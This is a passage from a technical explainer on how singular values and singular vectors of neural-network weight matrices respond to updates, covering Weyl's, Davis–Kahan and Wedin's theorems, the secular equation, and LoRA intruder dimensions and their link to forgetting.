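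The absolute changes are nearly equal, but the relative changes differ by a factor of more than 90. Weyl's theorem doesn't rule out the smallest singular value falling to zero, and reversing the sign of E lowers it to 0.047. A relative update size of 1.5% therefore guarantees a small relative change in σ₁ but not in σ₃.

### Why noise raises small singular values

W + E maps vₖ, the direction that W shrinks most, to σₖuₖ + Evₖ. The part of Evₖ along uₖ may lengthen or shorten this output, but any part perpendicular to uₖ can only lengthen it, by Pythagoras' theorem.

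Some of that extra length doesn't count towards the new singular value. If the perpendicular part lies along another left singular vector uⱼ, tilting the input slightly towards or away from vⱼ can cancel it, because W stretches vⱼ more strongly. No tilt can cancel a part outside the column space of W, the set of outputs W can produce. Such a part exists whenever the layer has more outputs than inputs.

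Stewart, in *A Note on the Perturbation of Singular Values*, turned this into a theorem. Let P be the projection onto the column space of W. Then

σ̃ₖ² = (σₖ + aₖ)² + bₖ²

where |aₖ| ≤ ‖PE‖₂, and bₖ lies between the smallest and largest factors by which (I − P)E stretches a unit input. The term aₖ can have either sign, whereas bₖ² is never negative. If σₖ is much larger than bₖ, the second term raises it by only about bₖ²/2σₖ, which is why the effect is second-order. If σₖ is much smaller, bₖ can determine the result almost entirely.

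The effect can be large in a transformer layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs. If the noise has standard deviation s, (I − P)E behaves like a Gaussian matrix with 12,288 rows and 4,096 columns. Its smallest singular value is about s(√12,288 − √4,096) ≈ 47s. The noise therefore raises every singular value of W below 47s to about that level or higher.

*Small singular values can increase in lower precision* (Boutsikas, Drineas and Ipsen, 2023) reports the same effect when rounding 4,096 × 256 matrices. In one matrix, 255 singular values lay between 0.1 and 10 and the smallest was 0.001. Storing the entries in 16-bit half precision raised the smallest to 0.004. In another, the smallest 28 singular values lay between 0.0001 and 0.01 and the rest between 1 and 100. Half precision raised the smallest from 0.0001 to 0.008. The paper also proves a lower bound on the new values that doesn't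 assume random noise. The bound applies if the small singular values are below ‖E‖₂ and the others are above 4‖E‖₂. It contains the same uncancellable term as Stewart's formula, minus corrections of third and higher order.

The column space of a full-rank square matrix is the whole output space, so bₖ is zero. The second-order term for the smallest singular value can then be negative, as in the worked example, where it lowers the estimate from 0.150 to 0.147. Sun gives the general expression for this term. Random noise still tends to raise a singular value that is much smaller than the noise and well separated from the rest. The new value is then approximately |σₖ + uₖᵀEvₖ|, whose mean square is σₖ² + s².

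These increases lower the condition number without necessarily improving the layer. When rounding raises a singular value from 0.001 to 0.004, most of the layer's output in that direction is noise. The smallest singular values of a rounded matrix may depend more on the rounding error than on the original weights.

### The distance to a lower-rank matrix

Weyl's theorem also shows how large an update must be to reduce the rank of W. If B has rank k or less, its (k + 1)th singular value is zero. Changing W into B therefore moves that singular value by σₖ₊₁, which requires an update with spectral norm at least σₖ₊₁. Keeping only the first k terms of the SVD achieves this minimum, because the discarded terms form a matrix whose largest singular value is σₖ₊₁. Hence

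min over B of rank at most k of ‖W − B‖₂ = σₖ₊₁

The same argument with Mirsky's theorem gives the minimum Frobenius distance, √(σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + …). This is the Eckart–Young theorem, whose Frobenius version Carl Eckart and Gale Young published in 1936. The theorem is the basis for compressing layers by truncating the SVD, which the section on quantisation and compression covers.

For an invertible matrix, the smallest singular value is thus the distance to the nearest matrix that sends some nonzero input to zero. For diag(10, 1, 0.1) that distance is 0.1, and adding the update diag(0, 0, −0.1), which has spectral norm 0.1, produces such a matrix. The update in the worked example has spectral norm 0.15, so it was large enough to reduce the smallest singular value to zero, but it was in the wrong direction to do so.

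### Multiplicative changes

Weyl's theorem can give a very loose bound on small singular values when the update scales with the weights. Suppose an analogue chip multiplies each output of the weight matrix diag(10, 1, 0.1) by an unknown factor between 0.99 and 1.01. The smallest singular value stays between 0.099 and 0.101, but the update can have a spectral norm of 0.1, so Weyl's theorem guarantees only that this singular value lies between 0 and 0.2.

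Relative perturbation theory covers such cases. Li (1994) studied how singular values change when W becomes D₁ᵀWD₂, where D₁ and D₂ are close to the identity. If D₁ and D₂ each scale the length of every vector by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, then every σₖ, from the largest to the smallest, changes by a factor between (1 − ε)² and (1 + ε)².

Any update to an invertible W can be put in this form, because W + E = (I + EW⁻¹)W. By the min-max characterisation, each singular value therefore changes by at most a fraction ‖EW⁻¹‖₂ of itself. The previous section showed that ‖EW⁻¹‖₂ is also the largest relative shift in the layer's output. In the worked example it is 0.87. This bound is too large to be of much use, but it proves that the smallest singular value stays above zero.

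Small relative errors in a matrix's entries can cause large relative changes in its small singular values. For example, the smallest singular value of the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.001) is about 0.0005. Rounding 1.001 to 1 changes one entry by 0.1% and reduces that singular value to zero.

### Equal spectra do not mean equal layers

A layer can change substantially even when its singular values barely change, so the most serious misuse of these theorems is to infer a small change in the layer from a small change in its singular values. Multiplying W on the left by any orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects the output space, leaves every singular value unchanged, as the 10° rotation in the background section did. If W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, then QW = (QU)ΣVᵀ, which is a valid SVD with the same Σ. For example, Q = −I changes the sign of every output without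 changing the singular values, even though the update, −2W, is twice as large as the original weights.

Reordering a layer's outputs is also an orthogonal transformation. Suppose we shift the rows of a classifier's final weight matrix, and the matching biases, down by one place and move the last row to the top. Each class then receives its neighbour's score, so every prediction changes, although the singular values of the matrix stay the same.

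A network can even learn without changing the singular values of its weight matrices. *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation* (2025) introduced POET, a method for training language models. As *POET-X* (2026) explains, POET keeps a random matrix W₀ fixed and trains two orthogonal matrices R and P, so that the layer's weight matrix is RW₀P. Training changes the singular vectors of this matrix but leaves its singular values as they were at random initialisation.

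Ordinary training doesn't impose this constraint, but rotation can still be a large part of the change. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-training turns the left and right singular vectors by nearly the same orthogonal transformation. (Measured spectra of fine-tuned models belong to the section on comparing a model with its base.)

The theorems also give a lower bound on the size of the update E from the changes in a weight matrix's singular values. If any singular value has changed by 0.3, the spectral norm of E is at least 0.3. The Frobenius norm of E is at least the root-sum-square of all the changes. An upper bound on the size of the update requires E itself, or information about how far the singular vectors have rotated.

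## Bounding the rotation of singular vectors

As the background section showed, even a tiny update can rotate singular vectors by a large angle if their singular values are close together. Bounds on rotation therefore divide the size of the update by a gap between singular values.

### Principal angles

Comparing singular vectors one at a time is unreliable because they are not unique. Reversing the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ together leaves W unchanged, and when two singular values are equal, any two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane of their right singular vectors can replace them. The subspace spanned by all the right singular vectors that share a singular value is the same whichever vectors are chosen.

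Let V and Ṽ be n × k matrices with orthonormal columns. The principal angles θ₁, …, θₖ between their column spaces are the angles whose cosines are the singular values of the k × k matrix ṼᵀV, which lie between 0 and 1. For k = 1, the only principal angle is the ordinary angle between two lines. Two planes in three-dimensional space always share a line, so one of their principal angles is zero and the other is the angle between the planes.

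Most theorems bound the sines of these angles. The sine of the largest angle, ‖sin Θ‖₂, is the greatest distance from a unit vector in one subspace to the other subspace. The root-sum-square of all k sines, ‖sin Θ‖_F, measures the total rotation and can be as large as √k. Ma (2024) proves in *Spectral methods* that if the columns of Ṽ⊥ span every direction perpendicular to Ṽ, the nonzero sines are the nonzero singular values of Ṽ⊥ᵀV. Computing small angles from these singular values is more accurate than computing them from cosines, because in 32-bit arithmetic the cosine of any angle below about 0.014° rounds to 1.

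Principal angles compare the subspaces spanned by k old and k new singular vectors, so the ith principal angle is not the rotation of the ith singular vector. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes principal angles as the tilt between corresponding singular vectors, which is accurate only for k = 1. In the background section's example of a 45° turn, both principal angles are zero for k = 2 because the old and new pairs of vectors span the same plane.

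### The Davis–Kahan theorem

Let W and E be symmetric. Pick a group of k neighbouring eigenvalues of W, let [a, b] be the interval from the smallest to the largest, and let V hold their eigenvectors. Let Ṽ hold the eigenvectors of W + E at the same positions in the ordered list. If every other eigenvalue of W + E is at most a − δ or at least b + δ, for some δ > 0, then

‖sin Θ‖ ≤ ‖EV‖/δ ≤ ‖E‖/δ

in both the spectral and the Frobenius norm. The gap δ mixes the two matrices: it separates the old eigenvalues inside the group from the new eigenvalues outside it.

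The core of the proof is an identity for one pair of vectors. Let v be an eigenvector of W with eigenvalue λ, and ṽ an eigenvector of W + E with eigenvalue λ̃. Then

ṽᵀEv = ṽᵀ(W + E)v − ṽᵀWv = (λ̃ − λ)ṽᵀv

so the overlap ṽᵀv equals ṽᵀEv/(λ̃ − λ) exactly. If v belongs to the group and ṽ doesn't, this overlap is part of the rotation, and the distance between the eigenvalues divides it.

*Notes on matrix perturbation and Davis-Kahan sin(Θ) theorem* extends the identity to whole groups. Let X = Ṽ⊥ᵀV, and let Λ and Λ̃⊥ be the diagonal matrices of old eigenvalues inside the group and new ones outside it. Then Ṽ⊥ᵀEV = Λ̃⊥X − XΛ. Subtracting the midpoint of [a, b] from all the eigenvalues doesn't change the right-hand side. If r is half the length of the interval, the first term now has norm at least (r + δ)‖X‖ and the second at most r‖X‖, so their difference has norm at least δ‖X‖, which gives the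 theorem.

For very small updates, the new eigenvalues hardly differ from the old ones, so δ approaches the gap in W. *Sharp error bounds for Ritz vectors and approximate singular vectors* (2018) accordingly gives an eigenvector's condition number, broadly meaning its sensitivity, as one divided by that gap.

### The same update with two different gaps

Let W = diag(1.01, 1), and let E have zeros on the diagonal and 0.01 off it, so that ‖E‖₂ = 0.01. When a 2 × 2 symmetric matrix with gap g receives an off-diagonal update c, its eigenvectors turn by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2c/g. Here tan 2θ = 2, so θ is about 32°. Replacing W with diag(2, 1) while keeping E the same widens the gap a hundredfold and reduces θ to about 0.6°.

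| | W = diag(1.01, 1) | W = diag(2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| New eigenvalues | 1.0162 and 0.9938 | 2.0001 and 0.9999 |
| Change in each eigenvalue | 0.0062 | 0.0001 |
| Rotation of the eigenvectors | 31.7° | 0.57° |
| Davis–Kahan gap δ for the top eigenvector | 0.0162 | 1.0001 |
| Rotation allowed by ‖E‖₂/δ | 38.2° | 0.57° |

Weyl's theorem allows the eigenvalues to move by 0.01 in both cases and gives no hint of the difference in rotation.

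### Wedin's theorem for rectangular matrices

Wedin's theorem covers the left and right singular vectors together. Let Uₖ and Vₖ hold the top k left and right singular vectors of W, and let δ = σₖ − σ̃ₖ₊₁, the kth old singular value minus the (k + 1)th new one. If δ > 0, the largest principal angle θ on either side satisfies

sin θ ≤ max(‖EVₖ‖₂, ‖EᵀUₖ‖₂)/δ ≤ ‖E‖₂/δ

The proof follows the same pattern as before, except that the two sides depend on each other. Let p be the sine of the largest angle between the left subspaces, q the corresponding sine for the right subspaces, and ε the larger of ‖EVₖ‖₂ and ‖EᵀUₖ‖₂. Expanding Ũ⊥ᵀEVₖ and then Ṽ⊥ᵀEᵀUₖ gives

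σₖp ≤ σ̃ₖ₊₁q + ε and σₖq ≤ σ̃ₖ₊₁p + ε

If t is the larger of p and q, then σₖt ≤ σ̃ₖ₊₁t + ε, so t ≤ ε/δ.

The gap can be bounded before anyone decomposes W + E, because Weyl's theorem gives σ̃ₖ₊₁ ≤ σₖ₊₁ + ‖E‖₂. Hence

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖₂/(σₖ − σₖ₊₁ − ‖E‖₂)

whenever the denominator is positive. This bound is below 1, and so informative, only if the gap in W is more than twice ‖E‖₂. Ma's version has an extra factor of √2 because it bounds a different distance: how far apart the two sets of basis vectors remain after the best possible rotation of one set.

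The only gap that matters for the subspace spanned by the top k singular vectors is the one between the kth and (k+1)th singular values. Chen and Lee (2022), in *Spectral Algorithms I*, point out that the top k singular values may even be equal, because reordering or mixing their singular vectors does not change the subspace.

For a group of singular values in the middle of the spectrum, Wedin's theorem requires a gap on both sides, and its bound grows by a factor of √2. In a layer with more outputs than inputs, the group must also lie at least δ above zero. Otherwise the update can turn the group's left singular vectors towards outputs that W cannot produce. Noise raises small singular values through these same outputs.

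### A version that needs only the original gap

The mixed gap δ can vanish even when W has well-separated eigenvalues. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2015) gives an example in which the eigenvalues 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 become 54, 37, 32, 23 and 21. For the middle three eigenvectors, the old eigenvalues range from 20 to 40, and the new fifth eigenvalue, 21, falls inside that range. So δ is zero and the theorem gives no bound, although both matrices are diagonal and the subspace doesn't turn.

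Their variant for symmetric matrices replaces δ with g, the smaller of the gaps on either side of the group in W:

‖sin Θ‖_F ≤ 2 min(√k‖E‖₂, ‖E‖_F)/g

For the singular vectors of a general matrix, the bound becomes

‖sin Θ‖_F ≤ 2(2σ₁ + ‖E‖₂) min(√k‖E‖₂, ‖E‖_F)/g₂

where g₂ is the smaller of the gaps between the squared singular values on either side. For the top k, this is σₖ² − σₖ₊₁².

The factor of 2 is necessary. Adding diag(−1.01, 1.01) to diag(3, 1) gives diag(1.99, 2.01), which swaps the order of the two eigenvectors even though the norm of the update is only slightly more than half the gap.

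The variant has no side condition on the new spectrum, so it is easier to apply when E is random or not yet known, and it saves a step in proofs. However, combining Wedin's theorem with Weyl's gives a tighter bound on the largest angle at a single cut in the spectrum whenever the variant is informative. The difference is large for weak directions. If σ₁ = 50, σₖ = 5, σₖ₊₁ = 4, and E has rank one and norm 0.1, the combined bound is 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11, while the variant gives 2.2, mostly because σ₁ appears in its numerator.

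The variant can still limit the total rotation when the combined bound fails. If W is symmetric and a rank-one update has norm equal to the gap between W's tenth and eleventh largest eigenvalues, the denominator of the combined bound is zero, but the variant gives ‖sin Θ‖_F ≤ 2. The squared sines of the ten angles therefore sum to at most 4 out of a possible 10, so the subspaces spanned by the top ten eigenvectors before and after the update must still overlap substantially.

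Yu and colleagues compared their variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem with the original on simulated covariance matrices, each estimated from 1,000 observations of 200 variables. Ten directions had twice the variance of the rest. Across 100 datasets, the median total rotation was 1.80, while the median bound was 7.30 from the variant and 376 from the original. The original gave no bound for 25 of the datasets. Neither median bound was informative, because the root-sum-square of ten sines cannot exceed √10 ≈ 3.16. In a second set of simulations, with more variables and an estimator designed for sparse covariance matrices, the variant's median bounds were between 1.90 and 2.69. The original's were between 7.2 and 17.3, so only the variant was informative in these simulations.

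### What rotation means for outputs

The output shifts by at most ‖E‖₂‖x‖, however far the singular vectors turn. In the example with the narrow gap, the eigenvectors turn by 32°, but every output moves by exactly 1% of the length of its input.

Rotation can be this harmless because W scales directions with equal singular values by the same factor. If k singular values all equal s, their part of W is s·UₖVₖᵀ. Multiplying Uₖ and Vₖ on the right by the same orthogonal matrix rotates both the left and right singular vectors but leaves this product unchanged. Rotating only the left vectors does change the outputs, as with the 10° rotation in the background section, but that requires a large E.

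The rotation matters when someone keeps, freezes or edits only some of the singular directions. Suppose we compress diag(1.01, 1) by keeping only its top direction. The compressed layer sends the input (0, 1) to zero. The update of norm 0.01 turns the top direction by 32°. If we compress the updated layer in the same way, it sends (0, 1) to a vector of length 0.53, so the output changes 53 times as much as it would without truncation.

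Wedin gives a bound for this case too. If Wₖ and (W + E)ₖ keep only the top k terms of each SVD, and δ is now the gap σ̃ₖ − σₖ₊₁, then

‖(W + E)ₖ − Wₖ‖₂ ≤ ‖E‖₂(3 + (σₖ₊₁ + σ̃ₖ₊₁)/δ)

For the narrow gap, this bound is 1.26 and the true difference is 0.54. For diag(2, 1), the bound is 0.05 and the true difference is 0.02.

Truncating to the old singular directions remains a good approximation even when the subspace rotates. If the engineer projects the updated layer onto the old Vₖ, the triangle inequality limits the error to σₖ₊₁ + ‖E‖₂. By Weyl's theorem, no matrix of rank k can have an error below σₖ₊₁ − ‖E‖₂, so the error from using the old directions is within 2‖E‖₂ of the minimum. A large rotation is therefore a problem mainly when the directions themselves matter, for instance when someone freezes them to protect a behaviour or compares two compressed models.

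The rotation of singular vectors also matters for methods that edit fine-tuning updates. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) computes the SVD of an update and uses principal angles to compare the subspaces spanned by the top right singular vectors. An angle near 90° means that one subspace contains a direction nearly absent from the other. The stability of these directions depends on the singular gaps of the update, not those of W. *Null-Space Filtering for Data-Free Continual Model Merging* (2025), which studies how to combine several fine-tuned models, proves that the main singular directions of such updates approximately align with those of the task's representations. Its proof uses Weyl's theorem to show that a gap remains and Wedin's theorem to bound the angle using that gap.

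### Applying the theorem to a real layer

The first step is to compute the singular values of W and the spectral norm of E, and to look for values of k where σₖ − σₖ₊₁ exceeds 2‖E‖₂. Choosing k this way, before measuring any angles, avoids picking the value that happens to show the most or least rotation.

The gaps between consecutive singular values add up to at most σ₁ = ‖W‖₂, so fewer than ‖W‖₂/(2‖E‖₂) of them can exceed 2‖E‖₂. If ‖E‖₂ is 1% of ‖W‖₂, fewer than 50 gaps can be that large, even in a layer with 4,096 singular values.

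Trained spectra often decay smoothly, which leaves fewer still. Suppose σₖ = σ₁/√k and the relative update size is 1%.

| k | Gap below σₖ, as a share of σ₁ | Bound on sin θ | Largest rotation allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.3% | 0.035 | 2.0° |
| 4 | 5.3% | 0.23 | 13.5° |
| 8 | 2.0% | 0.98 | 78° |
| 9 | 1.7% | 1.41 | no limit |
| 100 | 0.05% | none, as the gap is below ‖E‖₂ | no limit |

When the bound is above 1, the sizes of the update and the gap aren't enough to tell whether the subspace has turned.

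One remedy is to compare subspaces of different dimensions, which Wedin notes the theorem allows. We can compare the old top-10 subspace with the new top-20 subspace, for instance. The gap is then σ₁₀ − σ̃₂₁, which is at least 8.8% of σ₁ in this example. Every vector in the old top-10 subspace is therefore within 6.5° of the new top-20 subspace, although the theorem gives no bound here on the angle between the old and new top-10 subspaces.

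Using ‖EVₖ‖₂ and ‖EᵀUₖ‖₂ in place of ‖E‖₂ also tightens the bound. If E is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, its spectral norm is about 128s, but E multiplies the length of any vector chosen independently of it by only about 64s. For k = 1, this halves the numerator. Computing the gap from the new singular value σ̃ₖ₊₁ is also more accurate than estimating it with Weyl's theorem.

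The measured angles come from the SVDs of ŨₖᵀUₖ and ṼₖᵀVₖ, and they depend on the choice of k. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* describes keeping all the singular vectors of each matrix. For a square matrix of full rank, the complete sets span the whole space before and after any update, so every principal angle is zero. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) varies the number of leading left singular vectors within one matrix and reports the mean principal angle at each setting. This shows how the result depends on k, but a mean can hide the loss of a direction. If one of 100 directions turns by 90° and the others stay still, the mean is only 0.9° while the largest angle is 90°, so the largest angle is the one to report beside Wedin's bound.

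*Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to individual training steps. Its optimiser holds the spectral norm of each weight matrix at a fixed value R and takes steps of spectral norm ηR, where η is the learning rate. The top singular vectors can then turn by at most about ηR/(R − σ̃₂) radians per step. With the paper's learning rate of 0.01, this limit would be 5.7° if σ̃₂ were 0.9R. In a 330-million-parameter language model, the measured angles fluctuated rapidly from step to step, and the left and right vectors turned by similar amounts. That similarity is consistent with the theorem, which gives the same bound for left and right vectors, but a direct test would compare each angle with the bound calculated from the gap at that step.

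If the measured angle exceeds the bound, the calculation contains a mistake, most often a mismatched pair of subspaces or a gap taken from the wrong position in the spectrum. An angle far below the bound is normal, since most updates don't push the singular vectors in the worst direction. When the gap is too small for any bound to apply, the measured angle is still valid for that update, but it gives no guarantee for another update of the same size.

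## Predicting when a low-rank update creates a new dominant direction

LoRA keeps the weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows. Together they form an adapter, which changes the layer's weights to

W + E = W + γBA

The rank r is often between 8 and 256, far below the thousands of rows and columns in W. The scale γ is fixed, normally at α/r, where the user chooses α. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

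A low-rank update E acts along only a few directions, and one of them can become a new dominant singular direction of the layer. Worst-case theorems are too coarse to predict when this happens. Weyl's theorem limits the rise in the top singular value to ‖E‖₂ but does not determine whether it rises at all. Wedin's theorem guarantees that the singular directions rotate little only if the singular gap is more than twice ‖E‖₂. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, checked this condition on 9,840 pairs of a weight matrix and a trained adapter and found that none met it.

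Low rank does give one sharper guarantee. If E has rank r, the kth singular value of W + E is at most the (k − r)th singular value of W for k > r, so at most r singular values can rise above the old maximum σ₁. To find out whether any do, we need to know how E aligns with the singular vectors of W.

### The secular equation

For a rank-one update, a single equation gives the new singular values exactly. Let E = θpqᵀ, where p and q are unit vectors and the strength θ is the spectral norm of E. Let z be a singular value of W + E that is not also a singular value of W, with singular vectors ũ and ṽ. Then

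Wṽ + θbp = zũ and Wᵀũ + θaq = zṽ

where a = pᵀũ and b = qᵀṽ are the overlaps between the new singular vectors and the update's own directions. Write pᵢ = uᵢᵀp and qᵢ = vᵢᵀq. Taking components along uᵢ and vᵢ gives two linear equations for each i, and solving them gives

uᵢᵀũ = θ(zbpᵢ + σᵢaqᵢ)/(z² − σᵢ²)

The expression for vᵢᵀṽ is the same with a and b exchanged and pᵢ and qᵢ exchanged. Multiplying the first expression by pᵢ and the second by qᵢ, then summing over i, leaves

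a = θ(bP + aX) and b = θ(aQ + bX)

- P = Σ pᵢ²z/(z² − σᵢ²)
- Q = Σ qᵢ²z/(z² − σᵢ²)
- X = Σ pᵢqᵢσᵢ/(z² − σᵢ²)

The overlaps a and b can't both be zero, because z would then be a singular value of W. The two equations have a nonzero solution only if

(1/θ − X)² = PQ

This is the secular equation, and its positive roots are the new singular values. If W is not square, the sum for the longer side includes extra zero singular values. For an update of rank r, the same argument requires a 2r × 2r determinant to equal zero.

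The worked example in the section on singular values used W = diag(10, 1, 0.1) and set every entry of E to 0.05, so θ = 0.15 and p = q = (1, 1, 1)/√3. The equation then reduces to 1/θ = ⅓ Σ 1/(z − σᵢ). At the new top singular value, z = 10.0505, both sides are about 6.67.

If the update lies exactly along the top singular vectors of W, the equation gives z = σ₁ + θ, the upper bound from Weyl's theorem. Such an update strengthens an existing direction rather than creating a new one.

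### The threshold for a random update

Now suppose W is n × n and p and q are random unit vectors, independent of W. Each pᵢ² and qᵢ² averages 1/n, and the products pᵢqᵢ have random signs, so X is close to zero. The secular equation becomes

φ(z) = 1/θ, where φ(z) = (1/n) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

Let the entries of W be independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1/√n. For large n, the singular values fill the interval from 0 to 2, and for z ≥ 2 the average becomes φ(z) = (z − √(z² − 4))/2. This function equals 1 at z = 2 and falls towards zero as z grows. A root above 2 therefore exists only if θ > 1, and it is

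z = θ + 1/θ

The first-order formula for singular values then gives the overlap between each new singular vector and the matching direction of the update. As θ grows, z rises at the rate ũᵀpqᵀṽ = ab. Differentiating z = θ + 1/θ shows that this rate is also 1 − 1/θ². Since a and b are equal here, each squared overlap is 1 − 1/θ². Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, prove these limits for large matrices.

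| Strength θ | Weyl's upper limit | Top singular value of W + E | Squared overlap | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 2 | 0 | 90° |
| 1.1 | 3.1 | 2.009 | 0.17 | 65° |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 30° |

At θ = 0.9 the relative update size is 45%, yet the update has no visible effect on the largest singular values. At θ = 2 a new singular value appears at 2.5, separate from the rest, and its singular vectors are within 30° of the update's directions. In a finite matrix the transition is gradual, and the new singular value fluctuates around θ + 1/θ by an amount of order 1/√n.

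An update below the threshold can still change an output substantially. At θ = 0.9, the output for input q shifts by 0.9, while the original output Wq has a length of about 1.

An update concentrated in a single direction can reach the threshold with much smaller entries than random noise would need. In a 4,096 × 4,096 Gaussian layer whose weights have standard deviation w, the threshold is 64w. A rank-one update reaches it with entries of typical size w/64, or 1.6% of a typical weight. Gaussian noise with entries of that size stays far below it.

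The threshold depends on the shape of the spectrum as well as its top value. If W is a random orthogonal matrix, all its singular values equal 1 and there is no threshold, so even a random update of strength 0.1 raises the top singular value to 1.051. For a Gaussian layer with 4,096 outputs and 16,384 inputs, the threshold is 47% of the top singular value, compared with 50% for a square one.

### Intruder dimensions

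In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues found new dominant directions in real fine-tuned models and named them intruder dimensions. A singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a cutoff ε. The researchers count the intruders among the top k left singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix, and their main comparison uses k = 10 and a range of cutoffs.

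An intruder can lie within the space that the old singular vectors span. In n dimensions, a vector can have a cosine of only 1/√n with every vector in an orthonormal basis, which is 0.016 for n = 4,096. A low cutoff therefore identifies vectors that combine many old directions. Under a less strict cutoff of 0.5, an equal mixture of five old singular vectors counts as an intruder because its cosine with each is 0.45, even though an update can produce such a mixture just by rotating vectors whose singular values are nearly equal.

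*VeFA* (2025) makes a different objection, that cosine similarity is not invariant under symmetries of a network such as reordering its neurons. It instead defines intruders by their projection onto a subspace of old singular vectors. However, reordering the outputs of both matrices in the same way leaves every cosine unchanged. The objection matters only if the two models' neurons are in different orders, and fine-tuning does not reorder them.

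Shuttleworth and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, on RoBERTa-base and two generations of 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to at least 256. At rank 2,048, a LoRA model fine-tuned on mathematics had no intruders and closely resembled the fully fine-tuned model.

They also linked intruders to forgetting, which means a model getting worse at things it could do before fine-tuning. They measured forgetting partly by the rise in the model's loss on pre-training data. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97 across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, and 0.59 for LLaMA2-7B. Neither model showed a significant correlation between intruders and accuracy on the new task.

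One experiment tested whether intruders cause forgetting by multiplying the singular value of the top intruder in each matrix by a factor between 0 and 1. In a LLaMA2-7B model that LoRA had trained on mathematics at rank 256, a factor of 0.3 removed 33.3% of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. At rank 16, the same factor removed 46.5% of the forgetting but lowered accuracy on mathematics by 15%. In RoBERTa, scaling down a neighbouring pre-trained direction instead made forgetting worse, so the benefit does not come from shrinking just any large singular value.

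Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond LoRA* that intruder counts often did not match the gap between training and test loss on the new task, so more intruders do not always mean a worse model. Because that gap measures overfitting rather than forgetting, their result limits what an intruder count can diagnose but does not contradict the intervention.

### Intruders after full fine-tuning

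Full fine-tuning produces few intruders in language models. Shuttleworth and colleagues state in their abstract that fully fine-tuned matrices have none, but their results show only that these models almost never have intruders among their top ten singular vectors. Some appear further down the spectrum. After training on code, LLaMA2-7B had a similar distribution of intruders with full fine-tuning and with LoRA.

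Intruders with smaller singular values are weaker evidence of new directions, because the gaps between those values are small and even an ordinary update can mix neighbouring singular vectors.

Xie and Alanwar summarise the earlier work as finding no intruders after full fine-tuning, but they found intruders in 0.5% of the matrices of Qwen2.5-7B, or about one of 196. They found none in Llama-3.1-8B. Full fine-tuning had spread the updates over roughly 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B. Once the part aligned with the top directions of W was removed, the median strength of the largest remaining direction was below 1% of the predicted threshold in both models. The threshold therefore explains why intruders are rare here, but not why one appeared in Qwen2.5-7B.

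When Cadenhead and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-Base, an image classifier, on two datasets, full fine-tuning produced some of the highest intruder counts of any method they tried, although it produced some of the lowest for the language model RoBERTa-base.

### Testing the threshold on trained adapters

The random-matrix argument doesn't require W to be Gaussian. It needs the update to lie in a random position relative to W, so Xie and Alanwar could apply it to the measured singular values of real models. Their critical strength is

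θ̄ = 1/√(P(z₀)Q(z₀))

where every pᵢ² and qᵢ² takes its average value and z₀ lies slightly above σ₁. The small offset is necessary because P and Q become infinite at σ₁ itself. Multiplying the whole update by s* = θ̄/‖E‖₂ should bring it to the threshold. If s* is below 1, the adapter is already past it.

To measure the true threshold, they scaled each update by 25 factors covering a hundredfold range and recorded the first at which an intruder appeared among the top ten singular vectors, with a cutoff of 0.5. To avoid decomposing the full matrix repeatedly, they wrote the update in the coordinates of W's singular vectors. In these coordinates, W is diagonal and the update is the scale times the product of two thin matrices, UᵀB and AV. For a rectangular layer, up to r extra rows or columns hold the part of the update outside the span of the old vectors. With a rank-16 adapter, a 4,096 ×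 14,336 layer shrinks to a 4,096 × 4,112 core matrix. The core has exactly the same nonzero singular values as the updated layer, and the entries of its singular vectors are the overlaps with the old ones.

The 9,840 scans cover 18 adapters on seven base models, including a state-space model, which has no attention layers. About two-thirds of the scans come from one model, OLMoE, which has 64 parallel subnetworks in each layer. The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82.2% of matrices, averaged over adapters. The rank correlation between predicted and measured thresholds was 0.66.

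These figures are less impressive beside simple alternatives. Predicting each adapter's median measured threshold for all its layers scores 83%, but this requires the scans that the formula is meant to replace. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggested that a random update creates an intruder once its strength exceeds σ₁. That rule scores only 71% but has a slightly higher rank correlation, 0.72. The formula is more useful for finding the layers that have intruders at the adapter's actual strength. Given one layer with intruders and one without, it ranks them correctly 89% of the time on average.

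For a cleaner test, Xie and Alanwar built synthetic updates with a Frobenius norm of twice the critical strength, so a rank-one update in a random position should produce an intruder once it reached half its full size. It did so in every matrix, at a median of 0.500 of full size. Spreading the same norm over 16 directions delayed the intruders threefold. Updates along the top directions of W never produced any.

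The thresholds also predicted forgetting. Across 16 adapters, the median measured threshold had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the strength at which perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text rose to 1.5 times its original value. A further experiment scaled up only the layers above the threshold or only those below it, with the same total Frobenius norm in both cases. In Mistral-7B, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when the layers above the threshold were scaled up, and to 39 when those below it were. The difference was much smaller in Qwen and Llama, where scaling up the layers above the threshold did about 1.5 times as much damage as scaling up those below it.

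### Where the random model fails

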